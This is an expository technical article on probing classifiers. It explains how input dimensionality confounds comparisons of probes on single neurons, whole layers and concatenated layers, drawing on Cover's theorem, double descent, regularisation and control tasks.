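# Input dimensionality as a confound when comparing probes on neurons, layers and concatenated layers

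## Probes on one neuron, one layer and the whole network

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen property from a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes between its input and output. When the probe predicts well, they usually count this as evidence that the network represents the property. Researchers can give a probe the activation of one neuron, all the activations in one layer, or the activations of every layer joined into one vector. A probe with a longer input has more adjustable weights, so it can fit more patterns in the data, including meaningless ones. Input size is therefore a confound when researchers compare the three, because it changes with the part of the network being probed and can change the score by itself.

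Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks and compared the classifiers to thermometers placed at many points. Around that time, language researchers were doing much the same with word and sentence vectors. Developers now run activation probes on user-facing models to catch misuse, as Bakker and Louizos (2026) mention in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*.

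### The parts of a probing experiment

One example is part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word in a sentence with its grammatical category. "Book" is a verb in "they book a room" and a noun in "she closed the book", so a fixed list of words and tags will get some cases wrong. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) probed for 45 such tags using the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of hand-annotated English.

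The network in the example is BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues built at Google (*BERT*, 2018). BERT splits a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. It then passes these vectors through a series of layers, each of which recomputes every token's vector using the others. By the later layers, the vector for "book" can reflect the words around it.

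In this literature, a neuron is one coordinate of such a vector. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) state in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* that one dimension counts as one neuron even when a whole transformer block produced it. So "neuron 300 of layer 5" means the 300th number in layer 5's output vector.

While the probe trains, the network stays frozen, meaning that its own weights do not change. The experimenter runs the sentences through BERT once, saves the vectors, and from then on works only with pairs of a vector and a tag. The simplest probe is linear. It computes

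$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where $h$ is the vector of activations, $W$ is a matrix with one row per tag and one column per activation, and $b$ holds one constant (a bias) per tag. Each tag gets a weighted sum of the activations as its score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A multilayer probe, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), puts one or more hidden layers in between, as in $\mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h))$, where $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero. This lets it use combinations that a weighted sum misses, such as "this tag applies when exactly one of these two neurons is high".

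Training adjusts the weights until the probe gives high probability to the correct tags on a set of training sentences. Researchers then normally report held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on examples outside the training set. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) divides its sentences 70/15/15 into training, validation and test sets, and trains a separate multilayer probe on each of an encoder's 12 layers. In one experiment, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) splits the data by passage, so that no passage supplies both training and test examples. Tagging experiments usually split by sentence instead, so the test sentences are new but most of their words also appear in the training set. Learning only which tag usually goes with a word such as "table" can therefore still raise a probe's accuracy on the test set.

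Regularisation is any device that holds a probe back from fitting its training data too closely. A common one adds a penalty for large weights. Durrani and colleagues minimise

$$-\sum_i \log P_\theta(t_i \mid w_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2,$$

where the first term measures how badly the probe predicts the tag $t_i$ of each word $w_i$, and $\theta$ stands for the probe's weights. The $\lambda_1$ penalty drives many weights to zero and so favours a few neurons. The $\lambda_2$ penalty shrinks all the weights and tends to share the work among neurons that carry similar signals. Experimenters can also restrain a probe by giving it fewer hidden units, fewer training examples or fewer training steps.

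### Three sizes of input

BERT-base, the size of BERT that probing studies use most, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Durrani and colleagues also count the embedding layer, which supplies the input to the first of the 12, for a total of 13 layers and 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons. A probe's input dimension is the number of activation values it receives for each example. A linear probe needs one weight for every pairing of an input value with a tag, so with 45 tags it has 45 times as many weights as input values. The last column below gives the number of weights in a multilayer probe with 64 hidden units, the size Li and Subramani (2025) used in *Model Internal Sleuthing*. The counts exclude biases.

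| What the probe reads | Input dimension | Weights, linear probe | Weights, MLP with 64 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 1 | 45 | 2,944 |
| One layer | 768 | 34,560 | 52,032 |
| All 13 layers joined | 9,984 | 449,280 | 641,856 |

A layer probe takes as input all the neurons of one layer at one position, and a concatenated probe takes several or all layers joined end to end. Going from one neuron to one layer multiplies the number of linear weights by 768, while going from one layer to all layers multiplies it by only 13.

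A linear probe on a single neuron gives each tag a score that is a linear function of the neuron's value, and predicts the tag with the highest score. It can therefore predict each tag on at most one interval of values. To separate 45 tags, the neuron would need to keep each tag's values in a separate interval, and it would be surprising if any neuron did. Single-neuron probes are better suited to yes-or-no properties, such as whether a word is a plural noun.

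Concatenating layers produces much longer inputs in newer models. The language models that Bakker and Louizos monitor have layers of 2,048 to 4,096 neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 4,096, so a probe on all of them concatenated has 131,072 inputs per example. Their smallest dataset has 783 questions, and they use 60% of these (about 470) for training. They fit concatenated probes even when inputs far outnumber training examples, and note that such long vectors may complicate training, especially for non-linear probes.

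### What researchers want from each comparison

Comparing one neuron with its layer gives evidence about whether a property is localised. If a single neuron did nearly as well as the other 767 neurons in its layer combined, one could monitor that neuron, or perhaps edit it, and ignore the rest. Durrani and colleagues give such uses, including controlling bias and compressing models, as a reason to study neurons.

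Researchers compare layers to find where in the network a property is available. Li and Subramani ran linear and multilayer probes on every layer of 25 language models. In English, linear probes identified a word's inflection (plural, past tense and so on) at nearly every depth, with accuracy around 0.9 or above. Their accuracy for the word's dictionary form started high and declined in later layers.

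The concatenated probe tests whether a property is spread across layers. If it clearly beats the best single layer, this suggests that different layers hold different pieces. Durrani and colleagues also join the layers because single-layer scores can be too close to show where a property sits. Earlier work on a transformer version of ELMo, another language model, found layer 1 best for part-of-speech tagging, but layers 2 and 3 scored almost the same, so the result is weak evidence that the property sits in layer 1. Durrani and colleagues instead train one classifier on all the layers at once and look at which layers its most heavily weighted neurons come from. This puts the layers in direct competition, but when two layers carry the same signal, the regularisation partly determines which copy gets the weight.

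### Three readings of a higher score

Devlin and colleagues used a frozen BERT-base to label names of people and places. They scored 94.9 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, with the last layer alone and 96.1 with the last four layers joined. When the larger input scores higher, as it did here, there are at least three claims that could explain the gap.

One explanation is that the larger input contains more information about the property. A neuron is part of its layer and a layer is part of the joined vector, so the larger input always contains at least as much information as the smaller one. It could easily contain more when a tagger reads only one position, because the embedding-layer vector for "book" contains little information about the neighbouring words, and vectors from higher layers can add it.

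The larger input may also make the information easier to extract. Alain and Bengio based their case for probes on the distinction between how much information a layer contains and how easily it can be extracted. By the data processing inequality, a layer computed from the previous one cannot contain more information about the correct label than the previous one did, yet their linear probes kept improving with depth. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file in hexadecimal code. The printout holds more information, but a person could spot the danger quickly only from the photograph. Similarly, a joined vector may include a layer from which a weighted sum can extract a property, while the layer it competes with contains the same property in a form that a weighted sum can't easily extract.

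The remaining claim is about the probe alone, which had more freedom. With 449,280 weights instead of 34,560, it could fit its training examples more closely. Some of what it fitted, such as the usual tag of each familiar word, carries over to the test sentences even if the network has computed nothing about grammar. Hewitt and Liang warn more generally that if a representation keeps everything in the input, a flexible enough probe can learn any task from it, given plenty of labelled examples. This extra freedom is the confound when someone concludes that a property is "distributed across layers" because the concatenated probe scored highest. The extra weights could produce that result even if one layer held all the information.

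A larger input can also lower a probe's accuracy. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained linear probes to detect whether a text involves ambition, and compressed the activations to 20, 40 or 80 numbers before training. In layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, the probe with all 4,096 values reached 91% accuracy and the probe with 80 numbers reached 80%. But in layer 1 of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, the probe with 80 numbers reached 74% and the probe with all 896 values only 69%. The 80 numbers are computed from the 896 values, so the larger probe wasn't missing any information, and its lower accuracy must come from how it fitted its data. The accuracy gap between two input sizes therefore mixes effects that can work in opposite directions, so equal scores are no safer to interpret than unequal ones.

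In practice people often conflate the three claims. Belinkov (2021) observes in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, that researchers take a good score to show the "quality" of a representation, or the "readability" or "extractability" of what is in it, often without defining the term. I don't expect even perfect definitions to separate extraction from freedom completely, since "easy to extract" always means easy for some particular kind of probe.

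### Layers of equal width

Each layer of BERT-base has 768 dimensions, so a linear probe for 45 tags has 34,560 weights on any layer. Raw input size is therefore mostly not a problem when researchers compare layers of one such model, but it is when they compare a neuron with a layer, or one layer with several concatenated layers. It is also a problem when they compare models. A 45-tag probe on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 184,320 weights, more than five times as many as on BERT-base.

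Some networks also change width from layer to layer. In the image network ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio's probes took 256 input values in the early layers and 2,048 in the last ones, while the error rate fell from 94% to 31%. Because input dimension rose with depth, it could explain part of the improvement, though the layer-by-layer figures suggest that it explains little. Of the 63 points of improvement, 53 came between layers of equal width, and the error moved by only a point at two of the three places where the width doubled.

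Even layers of equal width can differ in how easily a probe fits them. The original ELMo has two contextual layers of 1,024 neurons each, and Hewitt and Liang's linear probe tagged parts of speech slightly better from the first (97.2%) than from the second (96.6%). The same probe also memorised arbitrary labels for words more easily from the first layer, a difference their selectivity measure captures. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer because it is closer to the input, and that the probe uses word identity when tagging. If so, the first layer's small lead may reflect word identity more than grammar.

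Li and Subramani found that layers also differ in how many directions of variation it takes to account for a fixed share, such as 90% or 95%, of the spread in their activations. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few directions suffice, although the activation vectors have as many components as in other layers. This collapse coincides with very large values in a few neurons. Activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B peak at around 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Even a tiny weight on such a neuron can sway a prediction, so the same penalty on weights restrains a probe differently in different layers unless the experimenter rescales the activations first. Probe accuracy stayed high in the collapsed layers, which means that directions with very little variation can still carry a property that a linear probe can read.

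## How more inputs change what a probe can fit

A linear probe on one neuron is a special case of a linear probe on that neuron's whole layer, namely the one whose other 767 weights are zero. Likewise, every layer probe is a concatenated probe with zero weights on the other layers. If $F_S$ stands for all the linear probes that read a set of neurons $S$, and $S$ lies inside a larger set $T$, then $F_S$ lies inside $F_T$ and

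$$\min_{f \in F_T} L(f) \;\le\; \min_{f \in F_S} L(f),$$

where $L$ is the loss on the training examples. So the best attainable training fit cannot fall when an experimenter adds inputs, whatever those inputs contain. Columns of random numbers would do. The argument also covers multilayer probes with a fixed number of hidden units. If the loss includes a penalty on the weights, the minimum of the total still cannot rise, because zero weights add nothing to the penalty.

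In practice, training accuracy sometimes drops after neurons are added to a probe's input. This can happen because training stops before the loss reaches its minimum, or because probes usually minimise a smooth loss rather than the number of errors.

### Counting the labellings a linear probe can fit

How much the fit can improve depends on the number of training examples. Suppose that $N$ examples each carry one of two labels. There are $2^N$ ways to assign the labels, and a linear probe can fit an assignment perfectly if some hyperplane (a flat surface, such as a line in two dimensions) has all the examples with one label on one side and all the others on the other side. The usual reference for how many assignments pass this test is Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*. For $N$ points in general position in $d$ dimensions, hyperplanes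 through the origin can separate

$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

labellings. General position means that no $d$ of the points are linearly dependent.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. Suppose a hyperplane separates the first $N$ points according to some labelling. If a hyperplane that does this can also pass through the new point, shifting it slightly puts that point on either side, so the old labelling yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields one. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so exactly $C(N,d-1)$ labellings yield two. Hence $C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1)$, and applying this rule repeatedly, starting from the two labellings of a single point, gives the formula.

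A probe with a bias can also use hyperplanes that miss the origin. Appending the constant 1 to every activation vector turns the bias into an ordinary weight, so a probe on $d$ neurons can fit $C(N,d+1)$ labellings. For one neuron and 1,000 examples, this is $2(1+999) = 2{,}000$ of the $2^{1000}$ (about $10^{301}$) possible labellings. A threshold can fall in any of the 999 gaps between neighbouring values, with either label above it, which gives 1,998 labellings. The other two give every example the same label.

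For larger inputs, it is easier to divide the count by $2^N$ and work with the share of labellings that a probe can fit. This share equals the probability that $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin give at most $d$ heads, where $d$ is the number of neurons. With 1,000 examples and BERT-base's 768 neurons, the probability of at most 768 heads in 999 tosses is almost 1. With 2,000 examples, getting at most 768 heads in 1,999 tosses is extremely unlikely, because 768 is about ten standard deviations below the average.

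| What the probe reads | Dimensions with bias | Labellings it can fit, 1,000 examples | Labellings it can fit, 2,000 examples | Examples at which it can fit half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 2 | 2,000 of $2^{1000}$ | 4,000 of $2^{2000}$ | 4 |
| One layer (768) | 769 | all but fewer than one in $10^{60}$ | fewer than one in $10^{24}$ | 1,538 |
| All 13 layers (9,984) | 9,985 | all | all | 19,970 |

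As the number of examples grows, the share of labellings a probe can fit drops abruptly from almost all to almost none. A probe on one layer can fit about 98% of labellings of 1,460 examples but only about 2% of labellings of 1,620. The share is always half at two examples per dimension, so *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) proposed twice the number of weights as the natural capacity of a linear classifier. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) includes a numerical check of the formula on random points.

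A related measure is the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way, for at least one arrangement of the points. For linear classifiers with a bias on $d$ inputs, it is $d+1$. A probe on one neuron can produce all four labellings of two examples. It can't produce all eight labellings of three, because no threshold gives the middle value one label and both outer values the other. The VC dimension is 769 for a probe on the layer and 9,985 for a probe on the 13 joined layers.

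Whether this capacity matters depends on the dataset. Bakker and Louizos train on as few as about 470 examples, fewer than the number of neurons in any one layer of their models. If the activations are in general position, a linear probe on any one layer can fit every labelling of those examples, so perfect training accuracy is uninformative. Part-of-speech tagging datasets can be much larger. Hewitt and Liang train on 39,832 sentences. The concatenated BERT-base probe can fit half of all two-way labellings of 19,970 examples, and taking just one word from each sentence would give about twice that many. The probe therefore could not fit an arbitrary label for each occurrence of a word in the training set, but it could still learn the usual tag for each familiar word, which is much easier.

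### General position and correlated neurons

Neurons in a trained network often carry similar signals, but this mostly doesn't violate the assumption of general position, which rules out exact linear dependence, not correlation. Suppose neuron 2 equals neuron 1 plus a little noise, so that their correlation is 0.99. We can replace neuron 2 with the difference between the two neurons, which is just the noise, and recover it by adding neuron 1 back. A linear probe can fit exactly the same labellings before and after the replacement, so the near-copy adds as much to Cover's count as an unrelated neuron would.

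A neuron that is an exact copy or weighted sum of others adds nothing to what a probe can fit, because the dimension in the formula is the number of linearly independent neurons. Identical examples also break the assumption. A static embedding gives every occurrence of "book" the same vector, so a probe cannot give two occurrences different labels.

Sources differ on how similarity between examples affects capacity. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024), a review, reports that a linear classifier can store more examples when they are correlated. *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron*, by López, Schröder and Opper, shows that the effect depends on the labels. With random labels, the capacity stays at two examples per dimension however similar the examples are, as long as they remain in general position. In their model, the examples come in similar pairs.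 As the members of each pair become nearly identical, the capacity rises towards four examples per dimension if they share a label and falls towards 4/3 if they have opposite labels. For most probed properties, similar activations presumably have the same label, so a probe can probably fit more examples with their real labels than Cover's figure for random labels suggests.

The near-copy is still harder for a probe to use than an ordinary neuron. If both neurons have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.14. The probe needs weights about seven times as large to use this difference as strongly as an ordinary neuron. Weight penalties and limited training restrict how large the weights can get, which Cover's count doesn't take into account.

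### Held-out accuracy

A probe can fit its training set perfectly and still do no better than chance on new examples. Given 1,000 examples with shuffled labels, a layer probe and a concatenated probe can both reach 100% accuracy on the training set, but both will average 50% on new examples. This is why researchers use random labels as an experimental control.

Cover's 1964 report also gives the probability that a new example is ambiguous, meaning that some hyperplanes that fit the training set put it on one side and others put it on the other. For a probe on $d$ neurons and a randomly chosen separable labelling, this probability is $C(N,d)/C(N,d+1)$. With 768 neurons and 1,000 training examples, it is almost exactly 1. With 2,000 examples it is about 62%, and reducing it to 10% takes about 8,400 examples for one layer and 110,000 for all 13. Cover excludes two things that help in practice: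 examples of the same class tend to cluster, and training algorithms tend to place the hyperplane midway between the classes.

Learning theory turns the VC dimension into a guarantee. In the version that Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, gives, the test error exceeds the training error by at most

$$\Omega = \sqrt{\frac{8}{N}\ln\frac{4\left((2N)^{d_{VC}}+1\right)}{\delta}}$$

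with probability $1-\delta$. For 100,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the allowance is 5 percentage points for one neuron and 87 for a layer of 768. An 87-point allowance is useless as a guarantee for a two-way classifier, which gets half right by guessing. *37steps' Curse of dimensionality*, from a site on pattern recognition, calls such bounds very pessimistic, and objects that Cover's analysis treats all labellings as equally probable, which real labels are not. These results describe what a larger probe could fit in the worst case. They don't predict its held-out accuracy on a real property.

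#### Peaking

Extra inputs can nonetheless lower held-out accuracy when data are few. *37steps' Hughes phenomenon* reports that people have observed this peaking many times in practice, but that Hughes's 1968 calculation does not explain it. *On the mean accuracy of statistical pattern recognizers* (Hughes, 1968) averaged a classifier's accuracy over all two-class problems with a given number of possible measurement outcomes. With a fixed training sample, average accuracy first rose with the number of outcomes and then fell. *On the Peaking of the Hughes Mean Recognition Accuracy* (Van Campenhout, 1978) showed that this peak comes from comparing models that are not statistically comparable. According to 37steps, Hughes averaged over a fresh set of problems at each size, so adding a measurement also changed the problems under study.

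Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, work out a case exactly. Their target is a number rather than a class: a weighted sum of $D$ independent features with total squared weight $\lVert\beta\rVert^2$, plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. They fit it by least squares from $n$ examples, using only $p$ randomly chosen features. For $p \le n-2$ the expected squared error on a new example is

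$$\left(\left(1-\tfrac{p}{D}\right)\lVert\beta\rVert^2+\sigma^2\right)\left(1+\frac{p}{n-p-1}\right).$$

As $p$ grows, the left factor shrinks because the model omits fewer features, and the right factor grows because the model has to estimate more weights from the same data. With $D=100$, $n=40$, $\lVert\beta\rVert^2=1$ and $\sigma^2=1/25$, the formula gives an error of 1.04 with no features, 1.72 with 20 and 25.7 with 38. The expected error is infinite with 39 to 41 features, because the model has barely enough weights to fit every training example, including the noise, and the weights that do this can be very large.

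Beyond that point, many sets of weights match the training data perfectly, and Belkin and colleagues use the set with the smallest norm. Their formula for this range gives an error of 1.57 with 60 features and 0.67 with all 100, the lowest value on the curve. This second fall in error is known as double descent. If the experimenter knew which features were most useful and added those first, a small input could do much better than the full one. For squared weights that decline as $1/j^2$, the error is lowest with 14 features, at about 0.12, and is still 0.67 with all 100.

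*A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) derives double descent for linear classifiers too, and finds that the position of the peak depends on the data. According to the review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), nonlinear learners can also show a peak where the number of examples matches the number of parameters. This matters for multilayer probes, which have several weights per input.

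An unpenalised least-squares probe trained on about 770 examples would be near its error peak on one BERT-base layer and far past it on 13 joined layers. The joined layers could then win even if the other 12 held no information about the property. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, cite an experiment in which adding random features to a linear classifier at its peak improved its performance. They also cite experiments in which a linear support vector machine, a classifier that keeps the boundary as far as possible from both classes, showed no peak. Belkin and colleagues note, citing related work, that a well-chosen L2 penalty removes the peak in least squares. Peaking is therefore mainly a risk for probes with weak regularisation or a penalty not tuned for each input size.

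### Penalties and the effective dimension

Because of penalties, the number of inputs overstates how freely most probes can fit their data. Statisticians measure this freedom in degrees of freedom, which Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani (2007), in *On the "degrees of freedom" of the lasso*, define as

$$df = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{cov}(\hat{y}_i, y_i),$$

where $y_i$ is a training target with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and $\hat{y}_i$ is the fitted value. An example adds 1 if its fitted value moves in step with its own noise and 0 if its fitted value does not move at all. Unpenalised regression on $p$ linearly independent inputs has exactly $p$ degrees of freedom, as long as there are at least $p$ examples.

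With an L2 penalty of strength $\lambda$, the definition gives

$$df(\lambda) = \sum_j \frac{s_j^2}{s_j^2+\lambda},$$

where $s_j^2$ is the sum of squared activations along the $j$-th principal direction of the training data. A direction with much more variation than $\lambda$ counts almost fully, and one with much less hardly counts. Suppose that in a layer of 768 neurons, 50 directions have $s_j^2 = 100\lambda$ and the other 718 have $s_j^2 = \lambda/100$. The probe then has about 57 degrees of freedom. Near-copies have a similar effect, since the difference between them varies so little. Two layers with the same number of neurons can thus have very different effective dimensions under the same penalty, particularly if one is among the collapsed middle layers that Li and Subramani found. The cost is that a property that sits in a low-variance direction becomes harder to read.

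The L1 penalty sets some weights to zero. Zou and colleagues prove that the degrees of freedom of the lasso, which is least squares with an L1 penalty, equal the expected number of nonzero weights. By their account, fitting one weight to the best of many candidate inputs uses more than one degree of freedom, so picking the best of many neurons does too. The lasso also searches for which inputs to keep, but the shrinkage of the remaining weights offsets that search. *Degrees of freedom in lasso problems* (2011) extends the result to linearly dependent inputs, where the degrees of freedom equal the expected number of linearly independent inputs among those kept. All these formulas are for regression, so they are only a guide for a softmax probe.

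The choice of penalty matters most when few neurons carry the property. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, trained logistic regression, a linear probe for two labels, on 100 examples in which a single feature determined the label up to some noise. As Ng increased the total number of features to 1,000, the error barely changed with an L1 penalty but rose quickly towards chance (50%) with an L2 penalty, even though Ng chose the strength of each penalty on held-out data.

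Ng also proves that the number of examples an L1 probe needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. If rotating the input space leaves a method's predictions unchanged, the number it needs grows at least linearly in the worst case. Such methods include logistic regression with an L2 penalty or no penalty, support vector machines and ordinary multilayer networks, so they cover most probes. When one neuron out of 9,984 carries a property, an L2 probe on the concatenated layers may therefore score below a probe on that neuron alone, because it has too few examples to find the neuron.

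Experimenters can also limit the dimension directly. Hewitt and Liang restricted the weight matrix of a linear tagging probe on ELMo to rank 10, so the probe first compresses 1,024 activations to 10 numbers and then scores all 45 tags from those. This cuts the weights from 46,080 to 10,690, but accuracy only fell from 97.2% to 97.0%, which means most of the full probe's weights were unnecessary for the real task.

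### Pooling noisy copies

Larger inputs can also raise held-out accuracy without any memorising. Suppose that the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and that each of $d$ neurons has the activation

$$x_j = 0.25\,y + \varepsilon_j,$$

where the noise terms $\varepsilon_j$ are independent and normal with standard deviation 1. Each neuron then has a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.25. The best prediction is the sign of the average activation. Averaging leaves the signal at 0.25 and reduces the standard deviation of the noise to $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the accuracy is

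$$\Phi\left(0.25\sqrt{d}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This gives 60% for one neuron, 84% for 16 and 98% for 64. The rule has no weights to fit, so an experimenter could write it down before seeing any training data.

Independent noise is an optimistic assumption. If every pair of noise terms has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the averaged noise is $(1+(d-1)\rho)/d$, which never falls below $\rho$. Accuracy then levels off at $\Phi(0.25/\sqrt{\rho})$. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes a large difference:

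| Neurons | Accuracy, independent noise | Accuracy, noise correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 16 | 84% | 74% |
| 64 | 98% | 77% |
| 768 | above 99.99% | 78% |

In the independent case, a probe on a layer of 768 such neurons would be almost perfect, while the best single neuron would look nearly useless. The layer would contain far more information about the label than any one neuron, but each neuron would represent the same thing, and nothing in the layer would have combined them.

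#### Random subsets of real layers

In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) measured something close to pooling in image classifiers. They kept a random subset of neurons in the last hidden layer, set the others to zero and recorded the test error, using 500 random subsets of each size. The layer had 512 neurons for two of the tasks, telling odd from even handwritten digits and sorting CIFAR10 images into ten classes, and 1,024 for CIFAR100, which has 100 classes. They did not retrain the output weights, so a larger subset could not fit the training data afresh.

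Doimo and colleagues compared each subset's error with that of an ensemble of 20 full-width networks. Above a critical size of roughly 50 neurons for the digits, 100 for CIFAR10 and 200 for CIFAR100, the excess error fell in proportion to $w^{-1/2}$, where $w$ is the number of neurons kept, so keeping four times as many neurons halved the excess. Below the critical size the error fell faster, which they attribute to new neurons adding features that the subset lacked. They take the $-1/2$ power as a sign of averaging, since the uncertainty of a mean falls at that rate. The drop is slower than in the calculation above, where every example has the same signal strength, because real images vary and some remain close to the boundary however many neurons one averages.

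Two further measurements support this reading. Above the critical size, a linear map could reconstruct the whole layer almost perfectly from a random subset, and the small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated between neurons. However, the pattern appeared only in networks trained with weight decay (an L2 penalty on the network's weights) until they made no training errors. It did not appear in a ResNet50 trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset, even with 8,192 neurons in the last layer. A subset of 4,096 could not reconstruct the rest, so extra neurons still added new information. The averaging result therefore can't serve as a general correction for input size.

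In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained a new linear probe on each random subset of neurons, which is closer to ordinary probing. In a ResNet50 pre-trained on ImageNet, probes on a random 20% of the 2,048 neurons in the second-to-last layer came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR10, and different random subsets performed almost equally well. Once the subset was large enough, $k$ random neurons also did about as well as the layer's top $k$ principal components, the directions with the most variation.

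Nanda and colleagues also report what share of neurons one can discard and still keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy. Converting the shares into counts shows that CIFAR10 needed only about 100 to 200 neurons in each of six networks, although their layers ranged from 384 to 4,096 neurons. Comparing percentages would therefore make the widest layers look the most redundant, even though the task requires a similar number of neurons in each network. The share needed also varies widely by task. In the same ResNet50, it was 10% for a dataset of 37 pet breeds, 50% for CIFAR100 and 80% for a dataset of 102 kinds of flower.

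### Memorising, pooling and different information

The flower result shows why a curve of accuracy against input size is hard to interpret. Accuracy that keeps rising until the probe uses 80% of a layer might mean that the flowers differ in many separate features, that each feature is noisy, or that a larger probe can exploit accidental similarities between training and test images.

When researchers say that a property is distributed, they usually mean that a probe does better with more neurons because the added neurons carry different information. Suppose half of all words are nouns, half of the nouns are plural, and the probe must detect plural nouns. One neuron perfectly indicates whether a word is a noun, and another whether it is plural. A probe on the noun neuron alone can reach 75% accuracy, because it has to guess whether each noun is plural. A thousand copies of that neuron would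 leave accuracy at 75%, with or without independent noise on each copy. Adding the plural neuron raises it to 100%, with one extra weight.

If a concatenated vector does better because it averages more noisy copies of a signal, then an equally large set of other copies should do about as well, wherever in the network they come from. Testing only on words absent from the training set should reduce the gain from memorising, while gains from pooling or a new signal should largely remain. Doimo and colleagues could rule out new memorising because they did not change the output weights. An ordinary concatenated probe learns new weights for every input size, so its lead over a single-layer probe can include gains from pooling, memorising and new signal.

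## Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang designed the control task to measure how much a probe can gain by memorising. It uses the same inputs and set of labels as the real task, but assigns each word a fixed random label. The only information from the network that can help predict these labels is the identity of the word, so a probe that predicts them well on new sentences must have learned which label goes with each word.

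### Building a control task

For part-of-speech tagging, the experimenter lists every word type (distinct word) in the corpus and draws one of the 45 tags for each, independently of the others. Hewitt and Liang drew from the real distribution of tags, so a tag that covers an eighth of the words in the corpus had a one-in-eight chance at each draw. They note that the exact distribution is not crucial. If $C(v)$ is the tag drawn for word type $v$, the control label of the $i$-th word in a sentence, $x_i$, is

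$$y_i = C(x_i).$$

Every occurrence of a word has the same label, whatever its context. If "book" happens to draw the adverb tag, it counts as an adverb both in "they book a room" and in "she closed the book". The experimenter trains a fresh copy of the probe on the same activations with these labels, then tests it on held-out sentences labelled from the same list. Selectivity is the difference between the two held-out accuracies:

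$$\mathrm{Sel} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{control}}.$$

The random tag of "table" gives no information about the random tag of "chair", so the probe has to recognise each word from its activation vector and memorise its tag. It can only guess the tag of a word that never occurred in training, so the highest possible control accuracy is the share of test words whose types occur in the training set, plus chance accuracy on the rest. Suppose that 3% of test words are new and the most common tag covers 15% of words. A probe that tags every known word correctly and guesses the most common tag for every new word then reaches $1 - 0.03 \times 0.85$, or about 97.5%.

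### Similar accuracy, very different selectivity

Hewitt and Liang compared several probes on the first contextual layer of ELMo. By default, their multilayer probes had 1,000 units in each hidden layer. All figures are percentages, and selectivity is in percentage points.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
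| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One small hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

The five probes are within 0.3 points of each other on the real tags but differ by up to 29 points on the control tags. The real-tag accuracies alone don't show that the probe with one hidden layer can learn an arbitrary tag for almost every word, or that its 0.1-point lead over the linear probe could come from that ability.

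The number of weights is only a rough guide to what a probe can memorise. The default probe with one hidden layer has 1,069,000 weights, against 46,080 for the linear probe, but size does not seem to explain the difference in how much they memorise. A small version of the probe with one hidden layer memorised 80.6%, much more than a linear probe of about the same size. The caption of the paper's results table gives the small version 10 hidden units, and so 10,690 weights, exactly as many as the rank-10 linear probe, which memorised 64.0%. The running text gives it 45 hidden units, and so 48,105 weights, slightly more than the full linear probe, which memorised 71.2%.

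Hewitt and Liang also tried the usual ways of restraining a probe. The most popular at the time was dropout, which sets a random share of values to zero during training. Zeroing 40% of values lowered the linear probe's control accuracy to 67.3% but slightly raised the accuracy of the probe with one hidden layer, from 92.8% to 93.4%. Stopping training early made little difference for tagging. Training on fewer sentences helped, which suggests that a probe needs fewer examples to learn the real tags than the random ones.

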